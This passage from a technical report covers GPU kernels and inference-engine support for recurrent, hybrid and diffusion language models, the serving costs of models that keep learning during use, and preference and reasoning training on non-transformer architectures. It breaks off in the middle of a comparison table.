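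$$\text{matrix products: } \frac{4 \times 128^3}{8192} = 1024 \text{ cycles} \qquad \text{exponentials: } \frac{128^2}{16} = 1024 \text{ cycles}$$

On a B200 GPU, attention's exponentials take as long as its matrix products, even though they involve far fewer operations. FlashAttention-4 works on two tiles at once, so that one tile's exponentials overlap with the other's matrix products. It also computes some exponentials with a polynomial on otherwise idle units, and skips rescaling when it isn't needed. It reaches up to 1,613 trillion operations per second, or 71% of the chip's peak. The H100 code couldn't run on the B200 unchanged, because the B200's Blackwell architecture doesn't support the H100's matrix instructions.

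So transformers also need new kernels from time to time. Their advantage is that many skilled people are waiting to write them.

### Recurrent layers in chunks

Without the function $\phi$, the linear-attention update is

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}$$

A program that literally follows this formula has to fetch the state, change it slightly and write it back for every token. Lahoti and colleagues calculate that Mamba does about 2.5 operations per byte moved when it generates text this way, which is less than 1% of what an H100 could do in the time it takes to move one byte.

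During training and prefill the whole text is available in advance, so the program can divide it into chunks. Let $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of one chunk as rows, and let $S$ be the state from all earlier chunks. Then

$$\text{output} = Q S + (Q K^{\top} \odot M)\, V, \qquad S_{\text{new}} = S + K^{\top} V$$

where $M$ is a table of ones and zeros that stops a token from drawing on later ones. Everything here is a matrix product except the masking and the additions. The only thing that passes from one chunk to the next is the state.

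In a small example, four tokens are split into two chunks, and each token has a key of length 2 and a single number as its value. The first two tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 3 and 5, so the state after the first chunk is (3, 5).

| Token | Query | Key | Value | From the state | From within the chunk | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 5 |
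| 4 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 4 | 8 | 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8 | 16 |

Processing the tokens one at a time gives the same answers. The state becomes (5, 7) after token 3 and (9, 7) after token 4, and multiplying these states by their queries gives 5 and 16.

The chunked form does more arithmetic than the direct update. When the chunk length equals the state width, Lahoti and colleagues' formulas give about 8 operations per token for each entry of the state, compared with 5 for the direct update. But with chunks of 128 tokens, a 16,384-token text needs 128 consecutive steps instead of 16,384, and the extra arithmetic runs on the fastest part of the chip.

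It took some time to find a design that allowed this. *Mamba* (2023) came with a custom kernel that ran the recurrence 20 to 40 times as fast as a standard PyTorch version, a speedup at least as large as the 20× Byrnes guesses for a whole model. However, the kernel made little use of matrix products. PyTorch's *Hybrid Models as First-Class Citizens in vLLM* (2025) credits Mamba-2 (2024) with solving this problem by restricting how the state can fade. All the entries in a head's state fade at the same rate, which makes the chunked form efficient.

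Lahoti and colleagues describe this restriction as giving up some of Mamba-2's expressive power for training speed. They also trace a longer series of simplifications, starting with S4, that left recurrent models unable to do some easy tasks, such as telling whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Mamba-3 solves that task by letting the state rotate as well as fade. The rotation is equivalent to rotating the keys and queries, which transformers already do to mark positions, so it adds little computation.

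Mamba-3 also has a version that uses some of the arithmetic capacity that sits idle during generation. It reads and writes four vectors per token instead of one, which takes up to four times the arithmetic but roughly the same memory traffic. A generation step takes 0.179 milliseconds instead of 0.156. Average accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters rises by 1.2 points, but the training kernels are about half as fast.

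### Where recurrent layers overtake attention

The original Mamba kernel was faster than FlashAttention-2 on texts longer than about 2,000 tokens. But a single layer's speed is a poor guide to a whole model's, and both kinds of kernel have improved since. Lahoti and colleagues timed complete models on prompts of different lengths, then on the same prompts followed by answers of equal length. They used Llama-3.2-1B, a transformer, running in vLLM as the comparison. The table gives each time as a multiple of the transformer's.

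| Tokens in the prompt | Prompt only, Mamba-2 | Prompt and answer, Mamba-2 | Prompt and answer, Gated DeltaNet | Prompt and answer, Mamba-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.96 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 1,024 | 1.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 2,048 | 1.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 4,096 | 1.93 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 16,384 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

For reading a prompt and generating output combined, the recurrent models overtake the transformer between 500 and 1,000 tokens. At 16,384 tokens they are nearly seven times as fast, because the transformer has to fetch its growing KV cache for every new token. For reading the prompt alone, they are still a third slower than the transformer at that length. A company whose users submit long documents and want short answers would benefit much less than one whose models reason at length.

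Kernel quality also affects comparisons between recurrent designs. In a test of single generation steps, Mamba-3 took 0.156 milliseconds, Mamba-2 took 0.203 and Gated DeltaNet took 0.257. But Lahoti and colleagues wrote the Mamba-3 kernel in a lower-level language than the one used for the other two designs' released kernels, so some of Mamba-3's speed advantage may come from the code rather than the design.

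### What compilers and kernel languages make easier

The simplest way to avoid writing every kernel by hand is torch.compile, a part of PyTorch that merges neighbouring operations in an ordinary program into one kernel, so intermediate values stay on the chip. It works well for normalization, gates and other simple steps, but it won't turn a token-by-token loop into the chunked form, because that requires new algebra.

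FlexAttention, also part of PyTorch, generates kernels in the style of FlashAttention from a short function the user writes to change or mask attention scores. This supports a diffusion model in which tokens within a block attend to one another in both directions. It doesn't support recurrent layers, because they replace the exponential scores.

For anything else, researchers can write kernels in Triton or TileLang, where the programmer describes the work on one tile and the compiler handles many of the hardware details. The flash-linear-attention library collects Triton kernels for recurrent layers. When vLLM added support for Qwen3-Next, a hybrid from Alibaba, it reused that library's kernels for the Gated DeltaNet layers. Lahoti and colleagues report that their Triton kernels for the basic Mamba-3 run about as fast as those for Mamba-2. This suggests that a close relative of an existing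 layer may need only modest work.

These languages don't guarantee good speed on a new chip. FlashAttention-4 ran up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version on the B200, a gap big enough to cancel a moderate saving in arithmetic. Zadouri and colleagues wrote it in CuTe-DSL, a lower-level language embedded in Python. CuTe-DSL code compiles 20 to 30 times as fast as the C++ they would otherwise have used, which shortens each round of trial and error.

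Triton programmers have since caught up. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) used TLX, a Triton extension that gives more control over the hardware, to write a kernel that beat FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average across 24 cases. It was 1.5% slower on the forward pass of left-to-right attention. They had to redesign how the kernel handles the running maximum and moves data, so Triton made the work easier but still required expertise.

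Triton also takes noticeable time to launch each kernel from the CPU, which matters when the kernel runs only briefly on the GPU. vLLM's engineers reduced this delay for hybrid models by recording whole sequences of launches and replaying them. Their new engine was slower than the old one when serving few users without full recording. With full recording, throughput rose by 2% to 18% for a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron hybrid and by up to 91% for a small IBM model.

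### Storing a recurrent state in software built for KV caches

An inference engine serves many requests in one batch so it can fetch the model's weights once and use them for all of them. New requests join as others finish. Since an answer's length isn't known in advance, vLLM divides the KV cache into blocks of 16 tokens and assigns a request another block when it fills its last one.

Recurrent layers don't fit this scheme. In the Nemotron hybrid, a KV block is about 64 KiB and the recurrent state, which the model overwrites at each token, is 2.57 MiB, according to PyTorch. vLLM's first engine, V0, allocated the recurrent states separately, and the operator had to guess how many requests would run at once. The server could crash if the guess was too high, and it turned users away if the guess was too low.

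The V1 engine manages both kinds of memory together, which requires blocks of equal size. Its engineers enlarged the attention block to 672 tokens, or 42 of the old blocks, and padded the state slightly to match:

$$42 \times 64 \text{ KiB} = 2.625 \text{ MiB}$$

The two kinds of layer arranged their data differently within the shared memory, so writing a recurrent state could corrupt another request's KV cache. To fix this bug, the engineers had to change the layout of the states, and then the layout of the keys and values for FlashAttention. Problems like this are hard to predict from a description of the architecture.

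Large services run prefill and decode on separate GPUs, which adds another complication because the stored memory has to be sent from one to the other. In *Disaggregated Serving for Hybrid SSM Models in vLLM*, Lucchesi and Hu (2026) describe extending vLLM's transfer code, which had assumed a single, uniform KV format, to support hybrids. SGLang sends the KV cache in pieces as they become ready, but it must send the recurrent state as one block at the end.

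### Going back to an earlier state

Prefix caching and speculative decoding both depend on discarding recent tokens. With a recurrent state, an engine can do this only if it has saved an earlier copy of the state.

*Marconi* (2024), an early study of prefix caching for hybrids, notes that saving copies of the state fills memory with large entries that each work only for an exact match. SGLang's version, described in PyTorch's *Hybrid Models Meet SGLang* (2025), stores text in a tree whose branches are different continuations of a shared beginning. Some points on the tree also hold a saved state. For a new request, the engine finds the longest match with a saved state and copies that state, so that other requests can still use the original. The existing kernels needed no changes. However, according to SGLang's documentation, the default version switches off overlap scheduling, in which the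 CPU prepares the next batch while the GPU runs the current one.

SGLang's developers first wrote separate cache code for each combination of layers, repeating much of the logic. LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) describes the replacement, a single tree with a rule for each type of memory. Ordinary attention can resume from any shared point, sliding-window attention needs only the most recent tokens, and a recurrent layer needs an exact saved state. The engine resumes from the latest point that satisfies every rule in use. Kimi K3's linear layers use the same rule as Mamba's, and a new design with the same needs could use it too.

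Speculative decoding has a similar problem, because the full model may reject some of the drafter's tokens. SGLang keeps a separate copy of the state for each drafted token, and the copy for the last accepted token becomes the new state. Qwen3.5-4B's state is 50 MiB, so four drafted tokens would take about 200 MiB per request. PyTorch reports 307 tokens per second for one user on the larger Qwen3-Next with a three-token draft window, and 325 with a wider search.

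vLLM supports speculative decoding for state-space models, but *ReplaySSM* reports that it was slower than ordinary decoding at the batch sizes services use. The paper proposes storing an older state and a short list of recent inputs, then recomputing what is needed from them. Rejecting a token then means deleting its input from the list, much as with a KV cache. This makes speculative decoding 1.87 to 1.96 times as fast.

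### Serving diffusion models

A diffusion model usually keeps attention, so it can use much of the transformer's GPU code. The inference engine's schedule is a bigger problem, because it is designed for requests that add tokens in order and never revise them. Google and vLLM's developers say the standard path lacked bidirectional attention, repeated refinement, generation in blocks and custom sampling.

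Engineers adapted existing features of inference engines. SGLang could already process long prompts in pieces, and LMSYS's *Power Up Diffusion LLMs* (2025) describes using this feature to process blocks of unfinished text. vLLM reused its code for handling drafted tokens, since the tokens in a block under revision are also provisional.

Early support was basic. The *SGLang dLLM Inference Guide* from inclusionAI, the group behind LLaDA2.0, gives launch settings that turn off prefix caching and allow only one request at a time. Batching is also difficult because some blocks settle after fewer passes than others. By default, SGLang now lets each request leave the batch when its block is finished, according to SGLang's *diffusion language models*.

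Memory can also limit the batch size. vLLM's deployment guide, *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, recommends at most four requests at once. For each request, the engine reserves memory for the probability of every possible token at every position in the block, or about 67 million numbers (256 positions × 262,000 tokens). DiffusionGemma's speed advantage may therefore be more useful to one person running it locally than to a service with thousands of users.

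Byte models would need a different change to scheduling. Their large transformer runs only at the end of a patch, and the requests in a batch would finish their patches at different times.

### How long support took

The table gives the delay from the publication of Mamba in December 2023 and of LLaDA, the first large diffusion language model to attract wide attention, in February 2025. The dates are announcement dates, so some of the code existed earlier.

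| Design | Support | Announced | Months after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba and hybrids | vLLM's V1 engine, with prefix caching still experimental | November 2025 | 23 |
| Mamba and hybrids | SGLang, with prefix caching and speculative decoding | December 2025 | 24 |
| Mamba and hybrids | Separate prefill and decode in vLLM | April 2026 | 28 |
| Mamba and hybrids | One cache tree for all combinations in SGLang | August 2026 | 32 |
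| Diffusion | SGLang framework | December 2025 | 10 |
| Diffusion | First diffusion model in vLLM | June 2026 | 16 |

Two years is probably much longer than the work required. Few people wanted to serve hybrids until companies released strong ones, and volunteers and companies put their effort into popular models. vLLM temporarily dropped support for Mamba when it moved to V1. A forum question, *Why V1 not support Mamba Models?*, quotes documentation that listed such models as unsupported, while vLLM's *v1 guide* now lists them as supported. But a request for someone to adapt Phi4Flash, a hybrid with an unusual form of attention, was opened in August 2025 and was still open a year later (vLLM, *Support Phi4Flash model in V1*, 2025).

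Later models in an already supported family become usable much sooner. LMSYS (2026) describes SGLang support for Qwen3.8 on the day of its release, including saved Gated DeltaNet states and speculative decoding across separate prefill and decode machines. DiffusionGemma also worked in vLLM at release, because Google had helped add it. A laboratory with a promising new architecture could likewise assign engineers to add support before announcing it.

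However, engineers would have to do some of this work before the model is finished. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own practice answers, so a slow inference engine slows training. They could start with a basic engine and add prefix caching for other users later.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large matrices, and the field took about three decades to accept the approach. Then researchers began using graphics chips (GPUs). In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two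 processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker thinks specialized chips make the problem worse for unusual ideas. She cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design whose operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs. When she wrote, developing a new chip took two to three years and cost $30–80 million, and manufacturers want a use that will last more than three years. Software can also put unusual ideas at a disadvantage. LISP and Prolog, the languages AI researchers favoured until the mid-1990s, suited logical rules much better than neural networks.

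*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) accepts that hardware influences research but argues that researchers can also influence hardware, for example by writing algorithms for chips that aren't widely available yet and so creating a market for those chips. Hooker expects manufacturers to support techniques once there is wide agreement that they are useful, but that doesn't help an idea that needs good hardware before anyone can be persuaded of it.

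The history of recurrent layers supports both views. Mamba's designers changed it to suit matrix hardware, which took away some of its ability, and later restored part of that ability without needing a new chip. Attention didn't fit GPUs perfectly either, and needed FlashAttention to avoid storing the scores. This makes it hard to say how much of the transformer's success comes from its design and how much from the work people put into it. Hooker acknowledges the general difficulty that nobody can observe how an idea would have done on different hardware.

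*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion might currently be neglected because chips favour transformers. Arithmetic seems unlikely to be the reason, since a diffusion model works on a whole block at once, which gives the chip larger matrix products than writing one token at a time. Text diffusion mostly lacked serving software, and engineers supplied a first version within a year.

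A design that needed new chips couldn't produce a sudden rise from existing data centres, because it would have to wait for manufacturers to make them. A design that runs badly on GPUs could still allow one if it needed very little arithmetic. Byrnes's brain-like system might be such a design, since Hooker notes that brains learn through local updates and don't seem to activate everything for each input. If it needed ten H100s at 40% utilization but reached only 1%, it would need 400, which many companies already have.

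## Serving a model that keeps learning

A model's weights normally stay fixed in use, so any machine that runs the model can handle any user's request. A model that keeps learning in use may need different weights for each user, and the cost of serving it depends mainly on how many of the weights differ between users.

### What one shared copy saves

To generate a token, a GPU has to fetch the model's weights from its main memory. An H100 can fetch about 3.35 TB per second, so with 70 GB of weights each step takes at least

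$$\frac{70\ \text{GB}}{3{,}350\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 21\ \text{ms}$$

A batch of 64 users shares that fetch, but the GPU has to fetch any private weights separately for each user.

| Private weights per user | Weights fetched per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, all 64 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 GB | 21 ms | 3,060 |
| 100 MB | 76 GB | 23 ms | 2,810 |
| 70 GB | 4,480 GB | 1,340 ms | 48 |

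With 100 MB each, the GPU fetches only 9% more. With a full copy each, output falls by a factor of 64. Even that is optimistic, because 4.5 TB doesn't fit on one GPU. In practice each user would need a separate GPU, and the company would need 64 of them to produce what one produces now. (The table leaves out the KV cache.)

The cost per token depends on how many requests share each set of weights, not on the number of users. A large firm whose staff and software agents keep 64 requests running at once could have its own full copy and pay about the same per token as it would for a shared model. A full copy for one person who asks a few questions a day would cost more per token.

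### Training on text as it arrives

The method in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, TTT-E2E, updates some of the model's weights $W$ after each batch of $b$ tokens in the user's text:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the prediction error on token $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the main experiments, a batch was about 1,000 tokens and attention covered the latest 8,000 tokens, so the model could still attend directly to text it hadn't yet learned from.

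Ordinary pretraining doesn't prepare a model for this, so the researchers had the model learn from each training text in the same way, then adjusted its starting weights to reduce its error along the way. This requires gradients of gradients, which the FlashAttention kernel they would have used doesn't support. Training on 8,000-token texts took 3.4 times as long as with full attention. They suggest writing a new kernel, or starting from an ordinary trained transformer and using the slow method only at the end of training.

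In use, the method reads 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as full attention. At 3 billion parameters, the largest size tested, it also predicted text slightly better. But it recalls details poorly. When the researchers hid a pass key in a 128,000-token text, the model found it 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention.

Only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the model's blocks change. Each of those blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. In the 760-million-parameter version, 88 million weights change, or about 12%. If the same share of a 70 GB model changed, each user would need about 8 GB for their own copy of those weights. By the calculation above, 64 users would then get about 370 tokens per second in total, roughly an eighth of the shared model's output.

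That comparison is unfair to the learning model for long texts, because an ordinary transformer also stores a lot for each user. Llama-3-70B's KV cache passes 8 GB at about 25,000 tokens and reaches 42 GB at 128,000. The learning model would need about 11 GB at either length, including a cache for its 8,000-token window.

Its private weights may be hard to shrink. When the researchers updated only one or three of the 24 layers in the 760-million-parameter model, it no longer benefited from longer texts as a model with full attention did. Updating six layers was enough, and updating twelve was hardly better.

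The extra computation seems manageable. The model learns from its own output, pausing for an update after about every 1,000 tokens. On an H100, the 760-million-parameter version takes about 9 milliseconds to process that much text. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the model first selects relevant passages, then trains only on those. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method was slower on shorter texts but needed less computation than some other test-time training methods as the text grew.

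### Memories that change at different speeds

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, put the learning in a separate small network. This memory, $M$, learns to produce a token's value $v_t$ when given its key $k_t$:

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2, \qquad M_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\, M_{t-1} + S_t$$

A token that the memory predicts badly produces a large gradient and therefore a large change. $S$ carries part of that change over to the next few tokens, and $\alpha_t$ is the fraction of the old memory to forget. The model recomputes $\eta_t$, $\theta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ for each token.

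Suppose the memory $M$ is a single number, currently 2, and a token has a key of 1 and a value of 5. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 5) = −6, so with $\theta_t$ = 0.1 the token adds 0.6. If another 0.1 carries over from earlier tokens, the total update $S$ is 0.7. If the memory also decays by 5%, to 1.9, it becomes 1.9 + 0.7 = 2.6, which is closer to 5. An engine that pauses a user's session has to save both $M$ and $S$, which takes twice as much storage as $M$ alone.

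The Titans models had 170 to 760 million parameters. Their memory module trained slightly more slowly than Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, partly because Mamba-2 has a highly optimized kernel. On one test of finding an item planted in a 16,000-token text, the best Titans version scored 95% and Mamba-2 scored 0%. The TTT-E2E paper reports much worse recall for a related design with 3 billion parameters, which found a pass key 43% of the time at 16,000 tokens and 1% at 128,000. The models and training differed, so this doesn't refute the Titans result, but it is a reason to test Titans independently at larger scale.

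Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, built their own small version of Titans because the original had no public code. The memory often helped, for example raising a ranking score in a film recommendation test from 0.34 to 0.43. But when they froze the rest of the model and let only the memory learn from news articles, 50 passes changed accuracy only in the fourth decimal place. They suspect that the frozen layers kept supplying keys and values that no longer suited the memory. The news experiment is more relevant to a model that is supposed to learn for months, because it tested whether the model improves with experience rather than whether it remembers one text.

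*Nested Learning*, from the same Google group, spreads the memory over a chain of feed-forward layers that change at different intervals. A layer with an interval of $C$ tokens collects its errors and then updates its weights $\theta$ all at once:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \sum_{\text{last } C \text{ tokens}} \eta_t \nabla L(\theta; x_t)$$

Layers with short intervals adapt to the current text, while those with long intervals hold older knowledge and may still have something that a faster layer has lost. The group's Hope model adds a form of Titans that also generates its own target values $\hat v_t$:

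$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) - \eta_t \nabla L(M_{t-1}; k_t, \hat v_t)$$

The bracketed part fades and erases old contents, much as Gated DeltaNet does, but $\alpha_t$ is now the fraction kept. The last term writes the new value.

To test continual learning, the group took Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, made their feed-forward layers changeable and trained them on 15 billion more tokens. The models had to learn new categories of text, such as types of banking query, in stages. They were more accurate than the alternatives tested, including an ordinary Llama given its examples in the prompt.

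According to the paper, updates take little compute because few layers change at any one time, but this doesn't reduce storage. Feed-forward layers hold about 5.6 billion of the larger Llama's 8 billion parameters. If they all changed separately for each user, each user would need about 11 GB of storage. An operator could presumably share the slow-changing layers among all users and store only the fast-changing ones separately for each user.

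### Small adapters on a frozen model

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each large weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$y = Wx + B(Ax), \qquad A \leftarrow A - \eta \nabla_A L, \qquad B \leftarrow B - \eta \nabla_B L$$

If $W$ is an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, it has 67 million entries. With a thickness of 16, $A$ and $B$ together have 262,144 entries, or 0.4% as many. About 190 such pairs take up 100 MB.

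Engines can already serve many adapters at once. They compute $Wx$ for the whole batch and then add each user's own correction. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presents a kernel that runs requests with different adapters together. It produced 12 times as many tokens as existing systems on the same GPUs and added only 2 milliseconds per token. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes serving thousands of adapters from one machine.

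These systems serve adapters that someone has already trained. Continual learning would require a modest addition: the operator would also have to train the adapters on each user's sessions and load the new versions between requests. It's less clear whether adapters can store enough of what the model learns. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes them as good for small updates but not for large changes in skill. The TTT-E2E result with too few layers suggests the same limit, although it concerns memory for long texts rather than adapters.

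### Jobs that frozen serving doesn't have

A service with private weights has to store each user's learner and send it to whichever machine handles that user's next request. A million users would need 8,000 TB of storage at 8 GB each, or 100 TB at 100 MB each. Moving 8 GB over a 50 GB/s link takes 0.16 seconds, which is tolerable at the start of a session. If a machine fails before saving, the operator can rebuild the learner by replaying all the text it has processed. Replaying 100 million tokens would take about 14 minutes with TTT-E2E's 760-million-parameter model, and longer with a larger one.

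Undoing a bad lesson is harder, because each update depends on the ones before it. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and each lesson moves it halfway to a target. A bad lesson with a target of 8 moves it to 4, and a good lesson with a target of 4 then leaves it there. Subtracting the bad lesson's change gives 0, but the good lesson alone would have given 2. The reliable method is to restore a copy from before the bad lesson and replay the later good lessons, so the operator has to keep old copies and a record of the lessons that followed each one. Thirty daily copies take 3 GB per user for an adapter, or 240 GB for 8 GB of private weights.

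Operators also first have to notice that a model has learned something bad. The news site Transformer points out that if a model updated itself after all user feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its original training.

When many copies of a model learn separately, their changes are hard to merge. Even with adapters, each copy's change is the product of two thin matrices, so averaging the matrices isn't the same as averaging their effects. If one copy has $B = 2$ and $A = 3$ and another has $B = 4$ and $A = 1$, their effects are 6 and 4, with an average of 5. Averaging $B$ and $A$ separately gives 3 × 2 = 6. An operator can add up the full products instead, but contradictory lessons may still interfere. It may be simpler to collect the copies' experiences and train one model on all of them.

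That would put different users' data into the same weights, and the model might then repeat one customer's secrets to another. A private adapter avoids this as long as the engine never loads the wrong one. The company can also remove a user's data easily by deleting the whole adapter. To remove one person's text from a shared model, it would have to retrain an older version without that text. Bugs would also matter more. The vLLM bug that let one request corrupt another request's cache could spoil an answer, but a similar bug in saved weights would keep affecting a user until someone found it.

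Testing would also be more expensive if each user had a personal model. Suppose a full set of tests takes 10 GPU-hours at $2 an hour. Testing one shared model would cost about $20 a night, and testing a million personal models would cost about $20 million. A company would have to test a sample, run a few quick checks on the rest, or limit how far each model can change from the version it tested. Because a personal model keeps changing, approving it for safety would mean approving the range of models it could become.

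### How much of the rebuild is avoidable

The cheapest way to avoid most of these jobs is to update one shared model every night. During the day it is an ordinary frozen model, so batching works as before and engines only have to discard old cached prefixes once a day. To reduce forgetting, developers can mix old text with the new. For a 70-billion-parameter model, training on a billion new tokens and a billion old ones takes

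$$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (2 \times 10^9) \approx 8.4 \times 10^{20}$$

arithmetic operations, or about 590 H100-hours at 40% utilization. That costs around $1,200. Reinforcement learning would cost more, and so would deciding what the model should learn. The main drawback is that everyone gets the same lessons, a day late, so the prompt or a small adapter would have to supply anything personal.

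Some people think even this is unnecessary. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special method. On this view, a model could keep months of work in its context. Llama-3-70B would need a 3.3 TB cache to hold 10 million tokens. A hybrid with attention in a quarter of its layers would still need about 0.8 TB, far more than any of the private weights above would take up.

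*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that a cache which grows with every user can't scale, so the lessons have to go back into the weights. It estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes to serving users and does little to improve the model. It adds that skills such as building a business can't be practised thousands of times in a simulator, so a model would have to learn them from real use. This is a good case for learning from deployment, but it doesn't show that each user needs separate weights, because a nightly update to shared weights could use the same experience.

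AI labs have talked about continual learning more than they have shipped it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that it might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. As Transformer reports their remarks, neither said what would count as a solution. The same article, from early 2026, describes frontier models as frozen after release. Claude's memory of a user was kept in a separate database that the model could consult, and Google let customers adapt Gemini with LoRA. Titans and Nested Learning were research projects.

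Serving systems therefore seem to need a large rebuild only if useful learning requires changing gigabytes of weights separately for each person. Even then, the need to rebuild would delay cheap public access more than the capability itself. A laboratory with 10,000 spare H100s could run 10,000 separate 70 GB learners at about 48 tokens per second each, and use them for its own research before it had worked out how to serve millions of customers.

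## Preference tuning and reasoning training on other architectures

Researchers developed most current post-training methods on transformers. These methods use a model's answers and the probability it assigns to them. A model with a changed sequence layer produces both, so developers can post-train it almost as they would a transformer. A diffusion model produces answers but not their exact probabilities, so researchers use estimates, which they are still improving.

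### What the recipes need from a model

The usual method of preference tuning is direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford published in 2023. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$. With $\pi$ for the model's probability and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for that of a frozen copy from before tuning, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

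If tuning has raised the better answer's log-probability by 2 and lowered the worse one's by 3, the bracket is 5. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start.

The two answers in a preference pair can come from other models. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that the difference in quality between the answers mattered more than how good either one was. Training Olmo 3 to imitate more of a stronger model's reasoning made it worse, but training it on preference pairs still improved it.

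Reasoning training often uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one question, and a checker or reward model gives each answer a reward $R_i$. The advantage of each answer is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose only the first and last of four answers are right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less so. If all four answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

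Writing answers is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch. For each token, the training code compares the current probability with the one the model gave when it wrote the answer, and maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(r A,\ \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

With $\epsilon$ = 0.2, a token in a right answer stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, which limits how much one batch can change the model.

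Neither formula refers to attention or any other part of the network, so any left-to-right model can supply the probabilities, including one that generates bytes.

### Reasoning training on hybrids

DeepSeek's R1, which made GRPO popular, came out in January 2025. Three months later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *M1* that they had used GRPO on a hybrid model. They converted a 3-billion-parameter Llama model into one with 6 attention layers and 22 Mamba layers, then trained it in stages. The table shows its scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest.

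| After this stage | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | 38 | 0 |
| Training on ordinary worked solutions | 45 | 0 |
| Training on long reasoning by other models | 74 | 17 |
| GRPO | 82 | 23 |

Most of the gain came from imitating other models' reasoning, which needs no special method. The order of the stages also mattered. When the team instead converted a transformer that could already reason and trained it on the same 8 billion tokens of reasoning, the converted model scored only 38 on MATH500. The team suspects that 8 billion tokens were too few to transfer the ability to reason. Goldstein and colleagues' converted reasoning model also lost much of its ability, so it may be better to convert a model first and teach it to reason afterwards.

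The team made only small changes to GRPO. They removed a penalty for moving away from the original model, because the penalty destabilized training, and added a bonus for varied answers. Transformer developers often drop the same penalty, so the problem wasn't specific to Mamba.

The software needed more work. VeRL, a popular library for reinforcement learning, couldn't record and replay GPU launches for Mamba during training. Fixing this made generation five times as fast.

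Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon-H1R*, trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid from TII, also using VeRL. They first trained it on 3.1 million examples, then used GRPO on mathematics problems alone. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, averaging about 20,000 tokens each by the end, or around 320,000 tokens per question. GRPO raised the AIME 2025 score from 79.6 to 83.1 and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 64.6 to 68.6, although this stage included no programming problems.

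Some of the code did depend on the architecture. To train on long texts, the engineers had to patch the model's layers so that they worked correctly when several GPUs shared one text. They also added support for the model to a library of fast training kernels. Such changes don't require a new training method.

The best evidence comes from pairs of models that differ in little besides architecture. *Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) reports that a small hybrid and a transformer reached comparable mathematics scores after identical post-training. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) compares inclusionAI's Ring-linear hybrids with the group's models that use ordinary attention. Across 17 tests, the smaller hybrid scores about 0.6 points lower on average than its counterpart. It matches its counterpart in mathematics but scores 3 points lower on LiveCodeBench and 5 points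 lower on DROP, a reading test.

The table gives AIME scores for these models and for MiniMax-M1, a much larger hybrid that is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' M1.

| Hybrid | Transformer | AIME 2024, hybrid / transformer | AIME 2025, hybrid / transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
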